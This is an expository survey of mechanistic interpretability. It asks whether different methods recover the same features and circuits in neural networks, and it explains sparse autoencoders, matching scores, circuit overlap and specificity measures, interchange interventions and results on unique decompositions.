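# Do interpretability methods recover the same reusable features inside neural networks?

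## Neurons, features, circuits and the question of shared parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, meaning its learned weights and the numbers they produce between input and output. Training sets those weights, not a programmer, so a network comes with no description of its parts. Researchers have to decide what to treat as a part before they can describe what it does, and they usually start from one question about one behaviour. It is unsettled how far studies that start from different questions find the same parts. The more the parts overlap, the more one study can use the results of another.

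Two studies of arithmetic show the difficulty. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three mid-sized models every sum of two whole numbers below 100 and concluded that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied how models work out dates, such as which month falls a given number of months after another. They found the days of the week on one circle and the months on another, and called these circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in the date tasks.

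Whether the two groups should have found the same part depends on how the network calculates dates. It could find the month five months after October by stepping around a ring of twelve, or by adding 10 and 5 and then subtracting 12. If it steps around a ring, dates and sums may have separate machinery; if it adds, both groups were studying the same adder. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses a single addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

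### Inside a transformer

All these models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Any number the network computes for a particular input is an activation. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

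The vector at each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after the layer, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two blocks. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and observe the effect later in the network.

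The attention block moves information between tokens using attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each token available to it, then copies a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position. GPT-J, one of the three models in the addition study, has 448 heads.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to the stream's size. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector after the nonlinear step. In older image networks, a neuron is likewise one scalar unit of a layer.

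In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how GPT-J adds two numbers, a small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries the numbers to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Heads and whole MLP blocks are the network's components. "Unit" is a broader term for whatever an analysis treats as a basic part, whether that is a component, a single neuron or something learned from data.

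### Directions, features and superposition

The activations of 512 neurons form one point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the direction along one axis. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, which makes the axes different from other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the network's weights to match would leave the computation unchanged.

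A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this token names a weekday". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the property is present. But some features need more than one dimension, as when a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Researchers also disagree about how to define "feature".

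Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features instead of just one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

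The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Olah and colleagues saw something similar between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. This overlap causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, and it leaves more neurons available for other features.

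Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues worked through a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, each corresponding to a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even though the model does not use superposition.

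### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, an analyst needs some way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

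where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on this input. An encoder computes the strengths with one matrix multiplication and then sets any negative result to zero. Writing x̂ for the right-hand side, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term, for reconstruction, penalizes the difference between the sum and the original activations. The second, for sparsity, penalizes having many directions active at once, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy activations well by using hundreds of directions at a time, which explains nothing. If λ is too high, it uses very few directions and copies badly. The sparsity term is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can write the same vector in endless ways. Fixing the length of each dᵢ prevents training from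 lowering the sparsity term by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but that assumes what has to be shown. The loss depends only on activations, not the network's output, so a latent can help to copy activations without playing a part in any behaviour. The analyst also chooses the number of latents. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and studied one of 4,096 in detail. They left open whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

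### Circuits and tests of cause

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that researchers have found to be causally responsible for a behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated text, predicting C after A B C A B. An early attention head writes into each position a trace of the token just before it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position with that trace and raises the probability of C. The units in this circuit are attention heads, but other circuits consist of MLP blocks, neurons or latents. A circuit rarely explains all of a behaviour; Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60–80% of the variation.

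Researchers use three basic tests to connect a unit with a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation tests whether the network uses a unit. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with zero, or with its average, and checks what the network then does worse. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only the helix's dimensions from the stream at the first number, the model's addition got worse by about as much as when they removed the whole vector.

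Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose the clean prompt is 23 + 45 and the corrupted prompt is 61 + 45. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activation at the first number. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt, replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one, and measures how much the score for 68, the clean prompt's answer, rises. If it rises a lot, that place carries the information about the first number that the network uses to compute the sum.

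Following Engels and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark pasted in their own mathematical description of the vector instead of the vector itself. Over 100 pairs of prompts, the true vector raised GPT-J's score for the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Their description, a helix with only nine terms, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A description that passes such a test captures most of what the network uses at that point, though another description might pass too.

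### The claims of 2020

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, which a team at OpenAI published in March 2020 after long study of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the last claim universality and described all three as "deliberately speculative". They modeled the claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

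They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several image networks with different designs. They wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to concentrate on a few important models if it mostly failed. Later evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues find better support for the view that networks converge on similar algorithms than for the view that they converge on the same internal representations.

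The phrase "across models and tasks" could also mean either that networks trained on different tasks share features or that one trained network uses the same unit for several tasks. Olah and colleagues' comparison concerns the first meaning, because they changed the task by looking at networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects, which changed the network as well.

### Four ways in which a finding can recur

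A researcher who reports that a unit "was found again" may mean any of four things, depending on what changed between the two findings.

| What changes | What stays the same | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| The run, for example its random seed | Network, task and method | The result is not an accident of one run |
| The task | Network and method | One unit serves several behaviours |
| The method | Network and task | The unit is more than a product of one method |
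| The network | Task and method | Training tends to produce such a unit |

A method that succeeds in one row may fail in another. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data. That is no evidence that a network computes with those directions, because a repeatable method can be biased in the same way every time. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, since many behaviours run through several redundant pathways and each method may have found a real one.

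Which row matters most depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who plans to remove a behaviour from a model most needs the comparison across tasks, because deleting a unit that also serves other behaviours will damage them too. Someone who builds a monitor on one latent of one deployed model needs agreement across runs and methods, and can ignore other networks until a new model replaces this one. A general theory of how networks represent the world needs the comparison across networks. The comparisons across tasks and across methods bear most directly on whether different investigations of one network find the same parts. Repeated runs of each method have to agree first, because if a method cannot find the same units twice, we learn little from its failure to match another method's units.

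The method row omits another difference, which is where the search starts. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Some researchers first divide a network into parts and then ask what each part does, while others first choose a concept and then look for the part that represents it. A search that starts with a concept is designed to return something for that concept, so two such searches with different concepts may return different parts even if the network has only one mechanism.

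The studies that found the weekday circle and the helix differed in task, search method and most of the networks they used. Engels and colleagues, who found the circle, grouped similar SAE latents and looked for circles among them, mainly in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found the helix, looked for repeating patterns in the vectors for successive numbers, mainly in GPT-J. Comparing the two results therefore cannot show which of these differences explains why one study found a circle and the other a helix.

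Researchers can carry findings from one study to the next more easily when their methods recover the same parts. A given neuron or attention head in Llama-3.1-8B is the same object for everyone who downloads the model, but a latent's number refers only to the dictionary it came from. If a second team trains its own SAE, the first team's "weekday latent" may have no counterpart there. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when only the seed changes. Circuits are also hard to compare. Even for the same behaviour, one study may describe a circuit of whole blocks and another a circuit of neurons, with different measures of success, so a reader cannot tell whether the second study confirms the first. Public collections of trained SAEs, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, ease the problem by giving everyone the same dictionary. But when teams agree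 on a latent because they downloaded the same dictionary, their agreement is no evidence that a newly trained SAE would contain it too.

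## How reuse and recovery are defined and measured

Suppose that a study of addition and a study of dates both list the same attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. A reader could draw four different conclusions from this, and they are easy to run together:

- Recovery: two searches found the same unit.
- Reuse: the unit does causal work in both behaviours.
- Shared role: the unit does the same job in both.
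- Specificity: the unit matters more to these behaviours than to others.

A search may return the same head for two behaviours because the search method favours certain heads, even if neither behaviour needs it. A head that both behaviours need may carry a number in sums but do something quite different in questions about dates. A head that does the same job in both, such as marking where the prompt begins, may also do it in every other task. Studies therefore need separate measures of whether a search finds the same head for both behaviours, whether both need it, whether it does the same job in each, and whether that job is specific to them.

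### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers can check for the recovery of an attention head by comparing addresses, such as layer 14, head 3. That does not work for latents from separately trained SAEs. As Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out, shuffling the latents of an SAE changes all their numbers but not what the SAE computes. Researchers compare the latents' directions instead, usually by cosine similarity:

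cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

This is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

To score two whole dictionaries of m latents each, a researcher also has to decide which latent to compare with which. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs:

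H = (1/m) max over π of Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

Mean maximum cosine drops the one-to-one rule and compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary:

M = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

In an invented example, two dictionaries have three latents each. Two latents in the first dictionary are near-copies of each other, and both have a cosine of 0.9 with the same latent in the second. The third has a cosine of 0.9 with a different latent in the second dictionary. The remaining latent in the second dictionary is perpendicular to everything in the first. M is then 0.9, which looks like excellent agreement, but H is only 0.6 because one of the near-copies must be matched with the perpendicular latent. The choice of matching rule seems to matter less on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got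 nearly the same set of matched latents.

An average can hide a mixture of close partners and unrelated pairs, so Paulo and Belrose also count matches. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which activations make it fire, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training* that in practice researchers detect a concept with the encoder direction and steer a model with the decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on each kind of direction, and they call a latent shared if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

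With many runs, a researcher can give each latent its own score. Gerasimov and colleagues compare one SAE with N others that differ only in their random seed, and estimate the probability that latent i reappears:

p̂ᵢ = (number of the N other SAEs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or more) / N

They call a latent stable if this value is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A low value does not show that the network lacks the feature, because several latents in one SAE may cover the same region of activation space as several in another but divide it differently.

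All these scores need a chance baseline, which is above zero because a random direction will be somewhat close to at least one of thousands of candidates. For two dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine is about 0.14. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained on physics equations, uses two random dictionaries of the same size as its baseline.

Random directions can be too easy a baseline to beat, though. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from the small language model Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine was 0.36 because all the activations lay to one side of the origin. After they subtracted the mean, it was close to zero. Directions that stay near the mean will therefore look alike whatever they represent.

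The same paper describes a second way to get high agreement that training did not produce. One SAE design, the archetypal SAE, starts every run from the same dictionary, so the distance between two runs is zero before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, meaning that runs from different starting points move towards the same answer. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the answer.

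### Why similar directions are not enough

Two latents can add the same direction on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into vectors. Li removed one latent and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output, then separately removed its match from another SAE and recorded the change δ′. The output error compares the two:

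ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

The sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

A simpler version of this error, measured at the layer where the SAE sits, shows how little of the comparison the cosine covers. On each token, one latent adds its strength z times its direction d, and the other adds z′d′. Expanding the square and dividing by Σz² gives

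layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' firing patterns (their strengths across all tokens), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. Suppose two latents are equally strong and have a cosine of 0.9 in both direction and firing pattern. Their error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is above the same limit of 0.25, so they fail, although most researchers would call a cosine of 0.9 a match.

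Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder directions among the latents. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the output test. Between 12% and 70% of real matches from different seeds passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the dictionary size.

The layer error is also an imperfect substitute for the output test. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, so two similar contributions had different effects in later layers. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the average correlation between the strengths of matched latents across inputs, which takes less compute but compares only their firing patterns, not their effects. Even passing the output test shows only that two SAEs have interchangeable parts, since SAEs of the same design may share a bias.

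### Why matching labels are not enough

Comparing the descriptions of latents would be much easier than comparing their directions. Public collections of SAEs come with a short label for each latent, which another language model usually generates from passages that activate the latent. But two latents with the same label, such as "references to coffee", may not be the same feature.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined the Llama Scope SAEs, one for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. More than 150 latents had labels that mentioned coffee, and three, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had exactly the label "references to coffee". The latents in layers 6 and 19 fired on and around coffee-related words. The latent in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about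 a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

The three latents also had different effects when the researchers amplified them. Without amplification, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a strength of 5, amplifying the layer 19 latent produced a fluent passage about drinking coffee, while amplifying the layer 6 latent produced little more than the word "coffee" repeated. With the layer 29 latent, the model still answered with a margarita at that strength and switched to coffee at 10.

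These latents came from three SAEs trained on different layers, so we shouldn't expect them to be identical, and steering often works differently in early and late layers. The example shows only that a shared label isn't enough to establish that two latents fire on the same text or do the same thing. The problem also arises within one layer. Layer 18 has five latents with slightly different coffee labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to fit each label. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets.

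A label summarises some of the inputs on which a latent fires and contains no information about the latent's effect on the output. Because labels are short, latents with many different firing patterns can share a label. A labelling model may also describe two nearly identical latents in different words.

### Building a circuit and testing whether it matters

When the units are heads, MLP blocks or neurons, it is hard to decide which ones belong to a task's circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) build each circuit from 1,000 examples of the task. For each example, they give every unit an attribution score, a fast estimate of how much patching that unit would change the answer. They keep the highest-scoring K percent of units as that example's circuit, Cᵢ.

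One of their two scoring methods is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It takes the difference between a unit's activation on the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The gradient measures how steeply the answer's score responds to that activation. Their other method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a different signal that also travels backwards through the network.

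The consensus circuit S(P) contains every unit that appears in at least a fraction P of the example circuits. Reuse@P is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(P) ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

The bars denote the number of units in a set, and ∩ denotes the units in both sets. In an invented illustration, four examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, c, f}. At P = 50%, the consensus circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so Reuse@50% is 0.75. At P = 100%, the consensus circuit is {a}, which covers one third of each circuit, so Reuse@100% is 0.33. Reuse@P means little unless the paper also gives P and K.

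Despite its name, Reuse@P measures how consistently the same units are recovered across examples of one task, not whether different behaviours reuse them. Its chance baseline is practically zero. If each example picked 10% of the units at random, no unit would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, so the consensus circuit would be empty. A high value rules out random picking, but a scoring method that returns the same units for any prompt could also produce one.

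Nor does a high value show that the units matter. To test this, Li and Subramani set the activations of the whole consensus circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of units damages a network, so they compare the result with a control: a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network

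Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 80% of sums right, 70% without the control set, and 30% without the circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. The control accounts for the 10 points of accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size, so the circuit isn't credited with the full 50-point loss. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits of heads and blocks for Boolean logic had high Reuse@P and low necessity, so high reuse does not guarantee high necessity.

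High necessity in each of two tasks is evidence of reuse only if the same units account for it in both. Two circuits may each be necessary for their own task but share only units that contribute nothing to either. Removing only the shared units and measuring the damage to each task tests for reuse directly. High necessity also does not show that a unit is specific to those tasks, since a unit that every task needs will have high necessity for all of them. Low necessity does not prove that a unit is unused, because a redundant pathway may take over when the unit is removed.

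### A worked example of overlap

The standard measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 units, the circuits for two tasks contain 100 units each. If both circuits were random samples of the network's units, each unit in one would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the other. They would share about 10 units, with about 190 units in at least one circuit, so their Jaccard index would be about 10/190, or 0.05.

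If two circuits of 100 units each share 70 units, together they contain 100 + 100 − 70 = 130 different units, so their Jaccard index is 70/130, or 0.54. The same overlap is 70% when divided by the size of one circuit, 100 units, instead of by all 130. For two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their units, J = s/(2 − s).

| Units shared, of 100 in each circuit | Percentage shared | Jaccard index |
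|---|---|---|
| 10 (expected by chance) | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 70 | 70% | 0.54 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.82 |

Papers report both percentages and Jaccard indices, so comparing their results can require converting one to the other. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium had 78% of their attention heads in common. If the circuits were equal in size, the Jaccard index would be 0.64. When sizes differ, a percentage can mislead because it depends on which circuit is the denominator. If a circuit of 50 units lies wholly inside one of 200, the shared units make up 100% of the smaller circuit and 25% of the larger, and the Jaccard index is 0.25.

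An overlap of 70 is far more than random drawing could produce, but random drawing may be the wrong baseline. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components that Li and Subramani study, but they make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 units in the example are MLP blocks, and the scoring method puts all 40 into every circuit and then adds 60 heads at random. Two such circuits would share about 44 units and have a Jaccard index of 0.28, more than five times the simple baseline, even though none of the overlap would be related to the task. A fair baseline has to draw the same mix of heads and blocks as the real circuits.

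### Measuring specificity

Overlap counts units and ignores how much each one matters. Li and Subramani's specificity gap measures damage instead. Write Δ(A, B) for the number of points of accuracy that task A loses when the researcher removes task B's circuit. The gap for task A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

In the invented example, suppose removing A's circuit lowers performance on task A by 40 points, and removing B's circuit lowers it by the same amount. The gap is 40 − 40 = 0. Both circuits matter a great deal to task A, but A's circuit is no more specific to that task than B's circuit is.

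The zero does not show which units cause the damage. To find out, a researcher can split the 130 units into the 70 shared ones, the 30 only in A's circuit and the 30 only in B's, and remove each group separately. Li and Subramani run this test too. If the 70 shared units account for all the damage in both tasks, A and B reuse them.

Testing whether other tasks need those 70 units requires keeping the removed units fixed and changing the task. Suppose that removing them lowers the scores on A and B by 40 points each and the score on a third task, naming capital cities, by 5 points. The units then matter much more to A and B than to the third task. If the third task also loses 40 points, the units look general-purpose. However, some tasks break more easily than others, so a random control for each task helps to distinguish a fragile task from one that depends on the units.

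How much a large gap reveals depends on which other tasks are in the comparison. A circuit for adding numbers may look highly specific when compared with circuits for trivia questions, but much less so when compared with one for subtraction. The average can also hide a related task that shares the whole circuit if several other tasks share none of it. A gap of zero can also mislead, because if accuracy on task A starts at 40% and removing either circuit reduces it to zero, the test cannot detect any further difference between the circuits.

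### Testing for the same job

To test what a unit does, which the measures so far don't show, researchers write down an algorithm the network might follow and check whether some part of the network behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. For the question "what month is two months after April?", one variable is the starting month. The experimenter takes a source prompt, such as "what month is six months after October?", and patches the activations thought to hold its starting month into the model's run on the first prompt, called the base. If the hypothesis is right, the model should add two months to October and answer December.

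Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of prompt pairs for which this prediction comes true:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[network's answer after the patch = algorithm's answer after the same swap]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The patched part is often a subspace, a set of k directions, instead of a whole vector. Feucht and colleagues replace the base activation h_b with

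h = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source activation and the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one. This changes the activation along those directions and leaves the rest alone. They find R by distributed alignment search, or DAS, which adjusts R until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, without changing the network itself.

Because the search trains R to succeed, a high IIA may reflect the power of the search more than the organisation of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They then trained flexible non-linear maps on language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence, such as by completing "After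 Anna and Paul left, Paul wrote to" with "Anna". The maps reached an IIA of 100%, although the models could not do the task. Restricting the map to linear functions, as Feucht and colleagues do, removes this particular problem but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. An untrained network, searched with the same kind of map, is therefore a better baseline than guessing, which would score about one in twelve for months.

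A high IIA on each of two tasks does not show that they share a part, either. If the researcher fits a separate R for each task, the two subspaces may lie in the same layer and point in different directions. A stronger test is transfer, which fits the intervention on one task and applies it to another without fitting it again:

transfer from A to B = share of task B's prompts on which the intervention fitted on A has the predicted effect

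Suppose a model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8. Patching its sum into a plain addition prompt should then make the model answer 14. A mechanism that tracked only a position on a ring of twelve could not reliably produce that answer, because 2 and 14 are the same place on the ring. Feucht and colleagues run patches like this, but in a subspace that combines what they fitted on both tasks. Their probe experiment is closer to a true transfer test, because they trained the probes only on plain sums and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours.

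Successful transfer is the best evidence on this list for a shared role, because the prediction depends on what the part computes and not only on whether the part is necessary. It is not evidence of specificity, since nobody has tried the same intervention on every other task. It also does not rule out a second mechanism operating alongside the first.

### Comparing circuits in different networks

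When two circuits belong to different networks, researchers can't match their heads by number, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model track noun phrases, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do so when the model is retrained from another seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits from different models can correspond.

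| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same thing, wherever they are |
| Positional | lie at a similar depth, either in the same layer or the same fraction of the way through |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | connect to other units in a similar way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

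Trott compares circuits across models on five axes: function, relative depth, timing in training, connections and configuration. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare cell types across brains by their gene expression, connections and firing, even though no two brains are the same. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and agreement on the other axes strengthens the claim. The induction circuit, which completes repeated text, does well on the first four axes. It appears in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training, and its two kinds of head always connect in the same way. Trott knows of no work on its configuration.

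The axes can also disagree. Trott measured how much attention each head pays to the token immediately before the current one, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia model. For a text of n tokens, the score for head h is

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to its predecessor, and the sum starts at the second token. In all four sizes, heads with a high score emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position varied considerably more. Two of these networks may therefore agree on when such a head develops and disagree on where it is. The score describes only where a head looks, so it cannot establish what the head does for the model's answers.

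Within one network, a head that appears in two tasks has the same position in both, so position can't show whether it does the same job in each. The functional and relational axes can still help. If the head receives input from the same earlier heads and passes output to the same later ones in both tasks, it is more likely to be doing the same job.

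## What mathematics says about unique decompositions

Activations alone do not determine a unique set of features, yet using any score for matching two sets of units means assuming that there was a definite set to find. For example, the pair of activations (3, 4) can be described exactly as three steps along one axis and four along the other, or as five steps along a single slanted direction. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further assumption, such as that the network's own axes matter or that only a few features are present at a time.

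### Rotations and the special status of neurons

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start with a network of two layers and no nonlinear function, which computes W₂W₁x. If O is a rotation and O⁻¹ reverses it, then

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

The network on the right has different weights and hidden activations, but it gives the same output for every input. Since O can be any rotation, a single hidden neuron could represent almost any mixture of features. Two researchers who each labelled the neurons of one version would list different parts for the same function.

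A nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero, so that it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The next layer therefore can't undo the rotation, though it can still undo a reordering of the neurons or, with this function, a positive rescaling of each one. For this reason, the neurons of an MLP block are called a privileged basis.

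Brown and colleagues tested whether training could overcome the problem. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated its layers at random, froze them and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

The nonlinearity rules out most rotations of a given network, but that doesn't make each neuron a feature. Nor does it mean that training always arrives at the same neurons, since many different sets of neurons can perform the same task. When Brown and colleagues paired up the neurons of two networks trained from different seeds, the correlation between paired neurons hardly rose as the networks got wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks.

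The residual stream of a transformer is closer to the linear case. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced a normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes, then rotated the stream of a 200-million-parameter model and adjusted the weights to match. The model's loss barely changed. Yet in a typical layer of the trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions.

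Elhage and colleagues suspect that some coordinates of the stream stand out because of Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the space of weights. A coordinate of the stream can therefore stand out merely because of how training works.

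### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Without axes to rely on, researchers usually assume sparsity. Mathematicians studied this assumption well before anyone applied it to language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, suppose that each data vector is y = Aa, where the m columns of A are the true directions and a holds their strengths. They prove that the data determine both A and a under three conditions:

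- Sparsity: each vector uses at most k of the m directions.
- Distinct directions: two different combinations of at most k directions never produce the same vector. This is the spark condition, and it holds when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent.
- Variety: the samples cover every set of k directions, with enough different strengths for each set.

Any dictionary of m directions that can express every sample as a combination of at most k of them must then match the original, except for the order and scale of its directions.

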